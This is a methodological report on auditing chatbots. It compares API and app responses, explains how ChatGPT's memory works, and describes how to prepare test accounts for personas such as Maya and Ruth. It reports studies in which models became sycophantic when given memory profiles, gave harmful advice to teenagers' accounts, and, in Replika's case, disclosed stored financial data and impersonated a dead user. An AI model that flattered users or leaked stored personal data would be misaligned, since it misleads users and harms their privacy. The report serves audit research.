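ChatGPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the app, while ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly better. The ChatGPT-4o result is fairly convincing, but both ChatGPT-5 differences could be due to chance, and the one in harmful behaviours is smaller than either standard error. The reversal is therefore uncertain, but an auditor clearly can't predict the app's score by shifting the API score by a constant amount.

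ChatGPT-5 was less harmful than ChatGPT-4o through both routes, but the API exaggerated the improvement. ChatGPT-4o's harmful score was more than six times ChatGPT-5's through the API and about three times through the app. A comparison made through the wrong route can therefore rank the models correctly but misstate the size of the difference.

ChatGPT-4o started out much worse through the API, but the gap narrowed as the conversations continued and disappeared after about 15 turns. Testing only the opening replies would have overstated the difference between the two routes over a whole conversation. The simulated user responded to what the chatbot wrote, so the conversations on the two routes also diverged, and later replies were to different messages.

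The research assistants often disagreed about individual behaviours. Their ratings of harmful advice, which matters most in many audits of teenagers' accounts, correlated at only 0.09. They agreed better on the overall totals, which correlated at 0.52. Using GPT-5 as the grader did not change the main results.

### The sources behind an answer

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared the API with the logged-out page rather than a signed-in account, and left web search on. They took 117 requests for product recommendations from datasets of real chatbot conversations and sent each one to ChatGPT and Gemini three times by each route. Their software sent the request to the API as soon as the page had answered, usually within a fifth of a second. Every page visit used a fresh browser profile and a connection from a Dutch home address.

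When ChatGPT's page and API were given the same question, the websites they displayed as sources had an average Jaccard index of 0.12, and in 61% of cases they had no website in common. Gemini's index was 0.15. Repeated answers from the same page had an index of 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.30 for Gemini, even though the repeats were usually about two hours apart. The difference in sources between the page and the API was therefore well above the variation between repeated answers from the page.

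The APIs and logged-out pages also displayed different kinds of source. ChatGPT's API displayed more manufacturers' websites, such as those of Nvidia and Asus, while its logged-out page displayed more technology magazines. Gemini's API displayed YouTube 44 percentage points more often than its page did. An auditor who used the API to measure how often ChatGPT sends shoppers to the companies selling the products would overestimate it. The researchers picked API models that seemed to match the pages, but they could not confirm the match for ChatGPT, so some of the difference may come from the models.

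However, the API listed the web pages that ChatGPT's search returned, which ChatGPT's own page does not display. The search returned an average of 37 web pages per question, and the final answer cited about three of them. An auditor needs the longer list to study how the model selects its sources, but needs ChatGPT's page to study what shoppers see.

On the logged-out pages, ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini. The products ChatGPT named varied when the same question was repeated. Two answers had an average Jaccard index of 0.18 for the products they named, though this is a lower bound because the researchers counted different names for the same phone as different products. One answer per persona would therefore be weak evidence of whether ChatGPT recommends different products to Maya and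 Ruth.

### What the 53% figure describes

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 53% is a rate for the API, and it is unclear whether the rate in the teenagers' accounts was higher or lower. According to a footnote in the Center's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the audit tested ChatGPT-4o, which Kirgis and colleagues later found to be more harmful through the API than in the app. Their finding suggests that 53% is too high for the app. But in the Center's own audit, more of the prompts led to harmful answers in the accounts than through the API, which suggests it is too low. Neither result can be used to correct the figure, because the two studies covered different topics and the Center did not use its two routes in the same way.

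A second figure from the audit has the same limitation. The AP report on CBS News says that ChatGPT volunteered follow-up information "nearly half the time". This matches the Center's finding that 297 of the 638 harmful API responses (47%) contained follow-up suggestions. That is 25% of all 1,200 responses. The requests were sent without the app's hidden instructions, and those instructions may affect how often ChatGPT ends an answer with an offer to do more.

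The Center could have obtained a comparable figure for the app by sending each of its 60 prompts 20 times from the teenagers' accounts, in separate conversations with memory off. At Wang and colleagues' pace of 150 questions every three hours, this would take one account about 24 hours, although a free account might reach its message limit sooner. The result would still describe only the Center's list of prompts, but it would reflect the effects of the app's instructions, its filters and the registered age.

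### Matching the route to the claim

The auditor should collect her evidence through the route used by the people her claim is about. She can use another route to prepare the test or investigate a cause, but then needs to confirm the result through the route those people use.

To show that a 13-year-old's account can receive a harmful answer, an auditor needs a transcript from such an account. The API can help her find promising prompts cheaply, as long as she doesn't discard every prompt that fails there. In the Center's audit, at least nine prompts that produced harmful answers in the accounts never did so in 20 attempts through the API.

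To estimate a rate among users, an auditor needs to test the mix of routes those users choose. If some teenagers sign in and others use the logged-out page, she has to test both and weight the results by how common each is. API responses belong in that average only if the claim covers products that other companies have built on the API. She also needs test accounts that resemble real users' accounts, because the chatbot may answer them quite differently from clean ones.

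When an audit compares personas, the choice of access route depends on how the personas differ. If they differ in registered age, plan or remembered conversations, the auditor needs signed-in accounts. If they differ only in wording, for instance because one user writes in dialect, she can use the API to test how the model responds to that wording, with a dated model version and hundreds of repeats. But the result applies to the model, and she needs a further test before extending it to the app.

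Wang, Kirgis and Uberti-Bona Marin and their colleagues all compared routes without comparing personas, so they do not show whether a persona's effect is the same on each route. An auditor can check this by putting a sample of her questions to both personas on both routes and calculating

*(Maya's rate in the app − Ruth's rate in the app) − (Maya's rate through the API − Ruth's rate through the API)*

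Suppose that, through the API, Maya gets unsafe advice on 50% of the questions and Ruth on 40%. If the app's rates are 30% and 20%, the result is zero, because the API overstates both rates by the same amount and so gives the right difference between the personas. If the app's rates are both 30%, the result is −10 points, because the difference found through the API does not exist in the app.

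## How memory across conversations works and how much it changes answers

None of the three comparisons of access routes involved memory, although most people who sign in leave it on. To describe what those people see, an auditor needs to know what the assistant stores about a user, when the model receives it and how much it changes the answers.

### Where ChatGPT's memories come from

ChatGPT's memory has several parts. The simplest is custom instructions, which the user types into the settings and ChatGPT applies to every conversation. Saved memories are short notes that ChatGPT writes during a conversation, for example about the user's diet. OpenAI says this system relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip, and that its notes tended to go out of date.

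In April 2025, OpenAI added a process it calls dreaming, in which ChatGPT reviews past chats in the background and selects details to remember, so a detail can now enter memory without any cue in the conversation. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that the version OpenAI introduced in June 2026 also updates memories as time passes. If an auditor leaves an account unused for a month between rounds, its memories may therefore differ in the second round.

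The table separates what OpenAI has documented from what users have worked out for themselves.

| Part of memory | Time of writing | Time of use | Visible to the user | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | When the user types them | Every conversation | In full | Official |
| Saved memories | During a conversation, with or without a request | Later conversations | As a list | Official, and visible in users' data exports |
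| Profile written from past chats | In the background | The start of each new chat, as of 2025 | As a summary, which may be incomplete | Existence official, time of use reverse-engineered |
| Old chats, files and connected apps | When the user chats, uploads or connects | When ChatGPT draws on them for an answer | The originals, and sources listed under a personalised reply | Official, but with no account of how ChatGPT selects them |

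The most detailed picture of the profile comes from people who got ChatGPT to print it. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) includes a long extract from the profile of its author, a software developer, covering his programming interests, his fondness for pelicans and his home town, Half Moon Bay in California. Willison cites Johann Rehberger's investigation, which concluded that ChatGPT keeps this summary up to date and inserts it into each new chat. A language model can invent text when someone asks for its hidden instructions, but Willison recognised himself in much of what ChatGPT printed.

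The extract ended with a list of Willison's country, device, app version, subscription plan and local hour, the age of his account in weeks, the number of days he had recently been active, and the models he had used before. If ChatGPT still inserts such a list, an auditor who gives Maya a new account and Ruth an old one is also changing the model's input, even if neither account has saved memories. However, Willison's extract predates the 2026 version, and nobody has shown that the model changes its answers based on an account's age.

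Memory also spoiled one of Willison's tests. He gave ChatGPT an ambiguous photograph of his neighbourhood to see whether it could work out the location, then realised it could have learned the answer from his earlier chats and had to start again. Another time, he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, and ChatGPT added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay". When he asked why, it said he had mentioned being there.

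Users can see more of the profile now than Willison could. AI Toolbox, a vendor that checked its guide against OpenAI's help pages in September 2026, says that users can read and correct a memory summary. But it also says that some controls have not reached every plan or region, and that the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can use. An empty summary therefore doesn't prove that ChatGPT has no stored information about the user.

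Descriptions of ChatGPT's memory go out of date quickly. In 2025, Willison concluded that archiving a chat kept it from influencing later ones. OpenAI now says that users who want ChatGPT to forget something must also remove it from their archived chats.

It is also unclear what free accounts remembered between the two versions. Willison says that memory of past chats began to reach free users in June 2025, while Gangwar describes dreaming as new to the free plan in 2026. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, also describes free users as benefiting most. Audits that used free accounts in both years may have tested accounts with quite different kinds of memory.

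Google's Gemini can use a person's entire web search history, and the Meta AI app uses activity on Facebook and Instagram, as Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. If an auditor signs in to Gemini with an old Google account, it may use years of her searches, even if she has never talked to a chatbot from that account. Anthropic's Claude also has a memory, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), but an auditor can't assume that it works like ChatGPT's.

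### What real users' accounts contain

Dash and colleagues studied the saved memories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, whom they recruited through a crowdsourcing site, mostly in Europe and the United States. Each had held at least 100 conversations and used ChatGPT for at least 90 days. The participants used their right under European data protection law to obtain their chat histories, then donated them to the researchers.

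ChatGPT leaves a standard message in the history whenever it writes to its list of saved memories. Dash and colleagues searched for that message and found 2,050 entries, all from 65 of the 80 users. An auditor could search a test account's data export for the same message to see which question prompted an entry. However, this method may count entries that users have since deleted, and it does not cover the profile that ChatGPT writes in the background.

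Only 84 of the entries (4%) followed a message containing wording such as "remember", "store" or "note that". ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without a detectable request. This fits poorly with OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, which describes saved memories as details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. Other OpenAI documentation, which Dash and colleagues quote, says that ChatGPT may also save useful details without being asked.

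An auditor therefore can't keep an account's memory empty just by never asking ChatGPT to remember anything, because the test questions themselves can produce entries. The conversations in which ChatGPT saved something contained 22,971 prompts, with about one entry for every 11 prompts. The rate across all conversations must be lower, because this count leaves out those in which it saved nothing, but a list of 20 personal health questions could easily produce at least one entry.

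Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* gives a better idea of how many users have no entries because it draws on a larger collection, the exports of about 1,200 donors from several countries, including India and Brazil. He found 12,112 different entries, of which only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had requested them. Of the donors, 766 had at least one entry and 577 had three or more, so roughly 36% had none, 16% had one or two, and 48% had at least three.

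A fresh account therefore resembles many real users in having no saved memories, but it lacks their chat history. Even the 15 people in Dash and colleagues' study who had no saved memories had each held at least 100 conversations, and ChatGPT can now draw on such conversations directly. Neither study explains why some users had no saved memories. They may have switched memory off, or their chats may have contained nothing that ChatGPT would save.

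Most of the entries Garimella found are mundane. About 65% contain nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working, such as a wish for concise replies. Names appear in 14.6% and locations in 4.2%. But 23 entries contain medical details such as drug names and doses, and some entries indicate that the user is a minor. More than a quarter of the users with entries had at least one that identified another person, such as a child or an ex-partner.

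Dash and colleagues classified 28% of their entries as personal data, and 7% as belonging to the categories that European law protects most strictly, mainly health. They also found that 52% of entries recorded something about the user's state of mind. Of these, 73% concerned the user's desires, 14% emotions and 11% beliefs. Language models did the labelling in both studies. In a sample of 100 entries, Dash and colleagues' own labels for personal data matched the model's only 74% of the time. Garimella calls his analysis a first pass that may contain errors.

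These findings suggest that a realistic memory for Maya, a 13-year-old, is more likely to include a biology project and a preference for short answers than a tidy statement of her age, family and worries. Ordinary preferences can also be confounds. If ChatGPT has saved Ruth's preference for concise replies, it may leave a warning out of its answer about caffeine pills for a reason unrelated to her age.

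Both collections consist of saved entries, which may matter less since the 2026 update. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user calls the change "really disruptive" because they had relied on saved entries to configure ChatGPT. A similar new study would also have to examine the profile.

### Experiments that give a model remembered text

Garimella proposes building controlled memory profiles, asking the same questions with each, and measuring how the answers change. Researchers have mostly done this through the API, by placing text about a user before a question.

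Jain and colleagues collected real conversations from 38 US college students, who spent two weeks using a chatbot that the researchers had built on GPT 4.1 Mini. Each student had one continuous conversation with it and sent 90 queries on average. The researchers then rewrote ten disputes from a Reddit forum so that any student might plausibly have asked about them. In every dispute, other forum users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

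Five models answered each dispute in four conditions: with no context, after unrelated conversations of similar length, after the student's own conversations, and after a memory profile that the researchers had prompted a model to extract from those conversations. The table gives the rate of sycophantic replies without context, followed by the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | No context | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
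|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1* | +2* | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5* | +3* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6* |

*\* Not statistically significant.*

The "+45%" reported for Gemini in the paper's abstract is a rise of 45 percentage points, from 30% to about 75%, not a relative increase of 45%. This estimate applies only to the eight students who were neither men nor liberal, because the regression lets the effect vary with gender and politics. Averaging over all 38 students with the published coefficients gives about 42 points.

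For three of the models, a profile had a much larger effect than the raw conversations it was built from, even though it contained less information. This is probably because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply and the conversations did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the context itself, but they did not test the instruction and the profile separately, so the 45 points are their combined effect.

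The unrelated conversations consisted of factual questions and writing tasks and contained nothing about the student, but they still made three models more sycophantic and one less so. If an audit compares Ruth's well-used account with Maya's empty one, the amount of text in Ruth's history could therefore change the answers even if the model ignores everything she has said about herself. The result for Llama is less reliable than the others because long contexts often made it produce gibberish, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

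Jain and colleagues also tested whether context makes political answers more agreeable to the user. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini proposed a US government policy on each of ten topics, with and without a student's conversations as context. The students rated how well each proposal matched their own views on a four-point scale. Context made no significant difference on average. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its proposals moved a quarter to half a point closer to that student's views, compared with when it could infer nothing.

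The students gave the two proposals different ratings 48% of the time. It is unclear how much of this was due to context rather than ordinary variation between proposals, because the students never compared two proposals that both lacked context.

### Separating the user's identity from other personal text

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined which part of the added text makes a model more agreeable. They generated 3,298 messages for 953 invented personas. Each message contained a claim and encouraged the model to agree with it. Fourteen models replied, and another language model checked whether each reply failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Its judgements matched those of human experts in about 92% of cases.

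The researchers varied whether the text before the message belonged to the persona supposedly sending it. In an invented example, a marathon runner insists that chest pain during training is harmless. A matched profile would describe that runner, and a mismatched one might describe a retired pianist. The researchers also added long conversations of about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), some with a persona's personal details and some about mathematics, science and coding. The table shows how each addition changed the rate of inappropriate agreement.

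| Text before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matched profile | +6.97 |
| Mismatched profile | Little change |
| Technical conversation | −1.45 |
| Conversations with personal details, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Matched profile, then technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Matched profile, then the same persona's conversation | +3.53 |

The matched profile made all 14 models more agreeable, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Conversations full of personal details also increased agreeableness, even when they were someone else's. So if a seeded account gets more agreeable answers, an auditor can't conclude from this alone that the model has taken account of who the user is. To check, she would need a third account with an equally personal history from a different persona.

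The profile's effect shrank when a long conversation separated it from the message. In 2025, ChatGPT inserted its profile at the start of each chat, so if an auditor asks all her questions in one chat, memory may affect the early answers more than the late ones. Starting a new chat for each question keeps the distance between the profile and the question the same.

These results seem to conflict with those of Jain and colleagues, whose ten disputes were not written for any particular student. Their profiles were therefore closer to the mismatched ones in the Meta experiment. Those had little effect, but Jain and colleagues' profiles raised sycophancy by up to 45 points. The instruction to personalise may explain the difference. Mismatched profiles may also have been easier to ignore because they contradicted details in the message, whereas any of the students could have been in the disputes.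 The two teams used different models and scoring rules, so their results do not show which explanation is right.

The wording of the message mattered more than the profile. Without any added text, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose senders seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those whose senders welcomed it. This 20-point gap was about three times the average effect of a matched profile. If an auditor has Ruth write more assertively than Maya, the difference in wording could hide any effect of their memories.

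Bhattacharjee and colleagues call their experiment a stress test and say that it does not estimate how often the problem occurs when real memories are sparse or noisy. Their profiles were coherent paragraphs about the person asking. Judging by Garimella's data, real memory lists mostly contain software projects and formatting preferences, much of which would be irrelevant to a given question.

### Planting political views in ChatGPT itself

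In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) opened three ChatGPT accounts and created two personas, each with four views typical of voters for one of the main US parties. The views concerned gun rights, abortion, vaccination, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. The researchers gave ChatGPT these views, without ever naming a party, either as custom instructions or through the product's own memory. They then asked it eight broader questions, using GPT-4o throughout.

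The researchers entered the custom instructions quickly but struggled to create the memories. ChatGPT saved nothing when they repeated the statements up to ten times, so they began discussing each view with it. It saved the Democratic persona's view on abortion after eight messages, then those on DEI and gun control after one message each. For the Republican persona, it saved nothing after 11 messages about gun rights, 20 against DEI and 10 about vaccination, and it argued against the last two views. The researchers finally told it explicitly to remember them.

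As a result, the two accounts differed in more than their politics. One had a history of several friendly discussions, while the other had a long argument and two direct commands. The saved text also differed. ChatGPT's note about the Democratic persona's support for abortion rights was several sentences long and included her reasons. If ChatGPT could also refer to past chats in these accounts, the argument itself may have affected later answers.

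Some answers followed the personas' politics. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested securing the border and reforming immigration to the persona with Republican custom instructions, and electoral reform and clean energy to the one with Democratic instructions. The differences were subtler when the personas used memory instead of custom instructions. Both received advice on education and unity, but the Republican version stressed national history and shared American values, while the Democratic one stressed underserved schools and DEI. All personas got much the same answers to questions about scientific news and the effects of climate change.

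The researchers also compared the vocabulary of the answers, using the Jaccard index on words instead of links. With memory, the Republican and Democratic personas' answers had an average index of 0.24. The Republican persona's answers with memory and its answers under custom instructions had an average index of 0.23. By this measure, two accounts with opposite politics were about as similar as two versions of the same persona, so the evidence for political differences comes from the researchers' reading of the answers.

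That reading lacks a baseline for how much answers vary by chance. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked six of the questions only once in each condition. When they repeated the two questions about recent events on another day, ChatGPT chose mostly different news stories for the same persona. They also noticed that one account received short paragraphs while others got headings and bullet points, and suggested that OpenAI might have been introducing a new style to some accounts before others. The border policy is hard to dismiss as chance because it fits the instructions so closely. Attributing the subtler differences in emphasis to memory would require repeated answers and twin accounts.

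Few real accounts have memories that record the user's political views. Political opinions made up about 2% of the 151 entries that Dash and colleagues placed in specially protected categories, or around three of 2,050 entries overall. The experiment shows how ChatGPT can respond when it has saved a user's political views, but most voters who use ChatGPT probably reveal their politics indirectly, through chats about work, news or family.

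### From a model's reaction to the product's behaviour

A remembered detail can change an answer in the app only if ChatGPT saves it, selects it for the new question and passes it to the model, and the model then reacts to it. Jain's and Bhattacharjee's experiments tested only the last step. Jain and colleagues say they could not study commercial memory features because providers do not offer them through the API. The 45 points therefore measure how Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the researchers' own profiles, which may be quite unlike the text that Google's app supplies.

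ChatGPT often fails to select relevant memories. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI measured ChatGPT's factual recall at 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. Its adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. The current system therefore still misses about one fact in six on the company's own tests. An auditor who has mentioned a heart condition in Maya's account can't assume that ChatGPT considered it when answering the question about caffeine pills.

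Memory should have a smaller effect in the app than in an API experiment, because the app sometimes fails to supply a relevant memory. Suppose that a profile raises the rate of unsafe answers by 10 points whenever the model receives it, and that the app supplies it for four questions out of ten. If those four are typical, the average rise across all ten is 4 points. But the profile may matter most on those four, since a memory system should supply a profile mainly when it is relevant, and only a matching profile had a large effect in the Meta experiment. The average rise would then be larger than 4 points.

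The product could also have a stronger effect than the experiments suggest. It may add facts about the account, as in Willison's extract, and its hidden instructions may lead the model to personalise more than the researchers' instruction did.

An auditor can test separately whether the app supplies relevant details from memory and whether the model's answers change when it has them. She first asks her questions in the app with memory on and with memory off to measure the effect in the product. She then sends the same questions to the API, with and without the account's memory summary before them. If the summary changes the API's answers but memory makes no difference in the app, the app probably didn't supply the relevant details. This isn't conclusive, because the summary may be incomplete and the app's filters could cancel out a change. To show how memory affects real users, she would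 still need a field evaluation, in which people ask the questions from their own accounts.

The results also depend on when the audit is run, because providers change memory and models independently. ChatGPT's memory of past chats reached paying users on 10 April 2025. In the same month, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o for being too sycophantic (OpenAI's post-mortem, cited in Bhattacharjee et al.). An auditor who saw a paid account's answers become more flattering that April would have struggled to tell whether the new memory or the new model was responsible.

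## Preparing the test account: memory off, reset or filled with a history

Before asking the first test question, an auditor has to decide what information the assistant will already have about Maya and Ruth. The auditor can turn memory off, use temporary chats, open a new account for every conversation, delete chats and memories between runs, or give each account a planned history.

| Preparation | What it removes | What may remain |
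|---|---|---|
| Memory off | Remembered details, from new answers | Old chats, custom instructions, usage record, safety notes |
| Temporary chat without personalisation | Memory and custom instructions, from that chat | Registered age, plan, usage record, safety notes |
| New account per conversation | Everything the provider tied to the old account | Network address, browser and device signals |
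| Deletion between runs | The chats and entries the auditor deletes | Copies elsewhere, usage record, safety notes |
| Seeded history | Nothing, since it adds a history | Whatever the test questions add to that history |

### Memory off

ChatGPT's memory switch is in its Personalization settings. Some accounts have separate controls for saved memories and chat history. According to OpenAI, turning off saved memories also turns off chat history, but turning off chat history leaves saved memories in place. The auditor should also clear the custom instructions and keep a screenshot of the settings.

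The old chats stay in the account, and ChatGPT may create memories from them if the user turns memory back on. If an auditor runs one round with memory off and a second with it on, the second may therefore draw on the first. Claude's memory, by contrast, does not later include conversations held while it was paused, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

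Claude can also search past chats on paid plans, and this search has a separate switch from memory. A user can turn memory off for a single chat, which then uses no memory, searches no past chats and saves nothing to memory. Other chats can still find that chat by searching, so the auditor needs to turn off search as well.

Turning off ChatGPT's memory does not disable its safety features. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that suggested a risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, separately from memory, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe-response performance improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and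 by 52% for harm to others.

These notes matter for audits that send many prompts from one account, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate's did. If an auditor repeated the Center's self-harm prompts today with memory off, the early prompts could still make ChatGPT more careful with the later ones. The auditor would then underestimate how often a teenager who asks only one such question gets a harmful answer.

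### Temporary chats

A temporary chat used to be a simple way to keep memory out of a test. But Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that since 27 August 2026 users have been able to let a temporary chat draw on their memories, plugins and custom instructions. By default, it still does not. Windows Report's undated *ChatGPT Temporary Mode Upgrade Brings Memory and Style Preferences* describes a similar change, so some accounts may have had the choice earlier.

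OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* calls the two options Personalized and Unpersonalized. The user must choose one before sending the first message. Neither creates memories unless the user saves the chat as a regular one. Both can still use safety-related context from earlier conversations.

Kirgis and colleagues ran their test in temporary chats. An auditor repeating it would now need to choose the Unpersonalized option and say so in her report. The Personalized option lets ChatGPT read a seeded account's memory without adding to it, so an auditor can ask many questions while the memory stays the same.

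Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and uses "the last 24 hours of your chat" as context for replies. It is unclear whether that context could include an earlier temporary chat, so the auditor should test for it or leave more than a day between questions.

A temporary mode may also lack some of the product's tools. Android Authority reported in August 2025 that Gemini's temporary chats could not use connected apps, and Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that Claude's incognito chats cannot create files or run code in the newest version of the product. Missing tools do not bias a comparison if both personas use the same mode. But an auditor who wants to estimate a rate for regular chats should also test a sample of her questions in regular chats.

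### A new account for every conversation

A new account removes the most stored information, including the usage record and any safety notes attached to the old account, but the provider may still recognise the auditor's browser or connection. Wang and colleagues warn that session tokens and a browser's "fingerprint" (the technical details that together can identify it) might affect answers even with memory off. They used new browser profiles and rotated their trials across several accounts so that no system's results depended on a single account.

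The sign-up details also need care, because OpenAI says ChatGPT may use the account name when it is relevant and the chat-history setting is on. A name like "Audit teen 03" could reveal that the account is for testing, and "Maya" could suggest a gender or background that the auditor did not intend to vary.

### Deletion between runs

Deleting a chat does not reliably delete the memories made from it. OpenAI says on its current help page that deleting a chat "does not necessarily delete" a separate saved memory, and its earlier announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, also told users to delete the memory itself. Claude keeps memory entries after the user deletes the conversation they came from. Google, by contrast, says that deleting a Gemini chat stops Gemini from using it to personalise answers, although saved instructions remain until the user deletes them separately.

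To remove a detail from ChatGPT, the auditor has to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned it and any other copies, including in the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* confirms that deleting a chat does not delete files saved separately. If she uploaded a school timetable to make Maya convincing, she has to delete that too.

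Two of ChatGPT's controls don't fully reset a test account. "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to a detail but leaves its source in place. "Delete and turn off memory" clears what the summary shows but keeps the past chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the auditor turns memory on again.

Deletion can also take time. OpenAI says that changes may not take effect immediately, and that it schedules information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days after the user turns off the chat-history setting. Google warns that deleting an email or photo from a connected app may take days to affect Gemini. It also keeps some data, such as how often someone uses Gemini, until the user deletes their Google account. An auditor with a work or school account may not be able to reset Gemini by deleting chats, because Google's *Find & manage your recent chats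 in Gemini Apps* says that those users cannot delete them.

Deleting chats and memories between runs is therefore the least dependable option. In a forum thread, *Understanding How ChatGPT Handles Context Across Conversations*, one user reports that ChatGPT still knew personal details after they had deleted every chat and memory, switched memory off, logged out and back in, and switched memory on again. Nobody has verified this report, and a delay or a forgotten custom instruction could explain it. An auditor can check whether the same thing happens in her own accounts.

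### Checking the reset with a planted fact

An auditor can test whether a reset cleared the assistant's memory by first telling it a harmless fact it could not guess, such as that her bicycle is called Marmalade. After the reset, she checks whether the assistant can still recall the name.

1. With memory on, she mentions the bicycle in an ordinary conversation and waits a day.
2. In a new chat, she asks what her bicycle is called. In another, she asks for a name for a second bicycle that would go with the first.
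3. If "Marmalade" appears, she applies the reset or setting she wants to check. If it does not, the assistant never remembered the fact, and she has to plant another one.
4. She repeats both questions several times in new chats, then again a few days later in case the assistant updates its memory with a delay.

The direct question shows whether the assistant can still retrieve the fact. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for personal context only when it is likely to improve a response, so the indirect question is closer to how memory would affect a test answer. The auditor should run the whole check in spare accounts with the same settings, because the bicycle would otherwise become part of Maya's history.

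If the fact reappears after the reset, the reset has failed. Even if it doesn't, other remembered facts, safety notes and usage records could still affect the answers.

Labels under an answer are weaker evidence than the planted fact. OpenAI says its list of sources may leave out factors that shaped a response, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says Gemini may display its "Your saved info" label by mistake.

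### When the test questions change the persona

If memory is on, Maya's first question can become part of her persona by the time she asks her fortieth. If Maya and Ruth ask the same questions, both accounts will probably gain similar entries, making the two personas more alike. At the rate Dash and colleagues found in conversations that produced entries, 40 questions would add three or four entries to each account. For comparison, the users with saved memories in Garimella's collection had about 16 entries each.

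Contamination of this kind can also create a false trend. Suppose an auditor asks one account ten questions about sleep, then ten each about caffeine, dieting and alcohol. Suppose also that a clean account would get unsafe answers to 20% of the questions on any of these topics, but each earlier block of ten raises the rate by 10 percentage points. The measured rate would then rise from 20% for sleep to 50% for alcohol, even though the topics do not differ.

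| Topic | One account, fixed order | Four accounts, rotated order | One new account per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Caffeine | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Dieting | 40% | 35% | 20% |
| Alcohol | 50% | 35% | 20% |

The topic makes no difference to how often the assistant gives unsafe advice, but with the fixed order the auditor would conclude that such advice is two and a half times as likely about alcohol as about sleep. With the rotated order, all four topics have the same average because each comes first in one account, second in another, and so on. That average is still 15 points too high for a user with a clean account. Only the separate accounts give both the right comparison and the right rate.

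With simple rotation, caffeine still comes straight after sleep in three of the four accounts, so rotation won't remove any particular effect that questions about sleep have on answers about caffeine. Drawing a new random order for each account is safer when there are enough accounts. To compare Maya with Ruth, the auditor can pair each Maya account with a Ruth account and use the same random order for both.

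A growing record of personal questions might make an assistant more agreeable, while safety summaries might make it more cautious, so the auditor can't correct for contamination by assuming it shifts answers in a particular direction.

### Giving the account a history

van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025), in *Dead Men Tell No Tales*, describe a small audit with seeded accounts. They wanted to know how chatbots handle a user's data after the user dies. They opened three accounts on ChatGPT and three on Replika, an AI companion app, and gave each one an invented name, age, country, hobbies and credit card number. After waiting a day, they asked six questions. In some they posed as the account's owner planning for death, and in others as a friend of an owner who had died.

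ChatGPT refused to reveal personal data or to impersonate the dead user. Replika disclosed personal and financial details and agreed to the impersonation. The Replika result is convincing evidence that a chatbot can disclose stored personal data, because the app could hardly have revealed the invented details without having kept them. ChatGPT's refusals are harder to interpret because the paper does not report a check that ChatGPT had remembered the card number, so they do not show that it was withholding stored data.

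The paper also doesn't report how many seeding conversations there were or whether the six questions shared a chat. If they did, or if memory linked them, the chatbot had already received messages from a living owner when the "friend" announced the death. The audit had no account with a neutral history for comparison. This matters little for showing that Replika can disclose a card number, but the audit cannot show how seeding changed the answers.

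The right amount of history depends on which users the auditor wants to describe. Two conversations a day for 14 days, with four user messages in each, would give an account 28 conversations and 112 user messages. That is slightly more than the students in Jain and colleagues' experiment sent in two weeks, but far less than the regular users in Dash and colleagues' study had. An auditor could reasonably use this plan to represent someone in their first weeks with a chatbot, but not someone who has used it every evening for a year.

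An auditor should fix the number of seeding conversations in advance and record what the assistant stores in memory. Otherwise the personas' histories can end up unequal, as they did in Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's study. If one persona needs more seeding conversations than planned, the auditor should add the same number for all the others.

Most of the conversations should be mundane, since most real memories are. Maya might ask about a biology project, a football team and a broken phone, and Ruth about a work rota, a recipe and marathon training. Neither should mention the test topics. If Maya has already discussed caffeine, the assistant may repeat its earlier advice, and the auditor would then be measuring the effect of that conversation rather than the effect of the persona.

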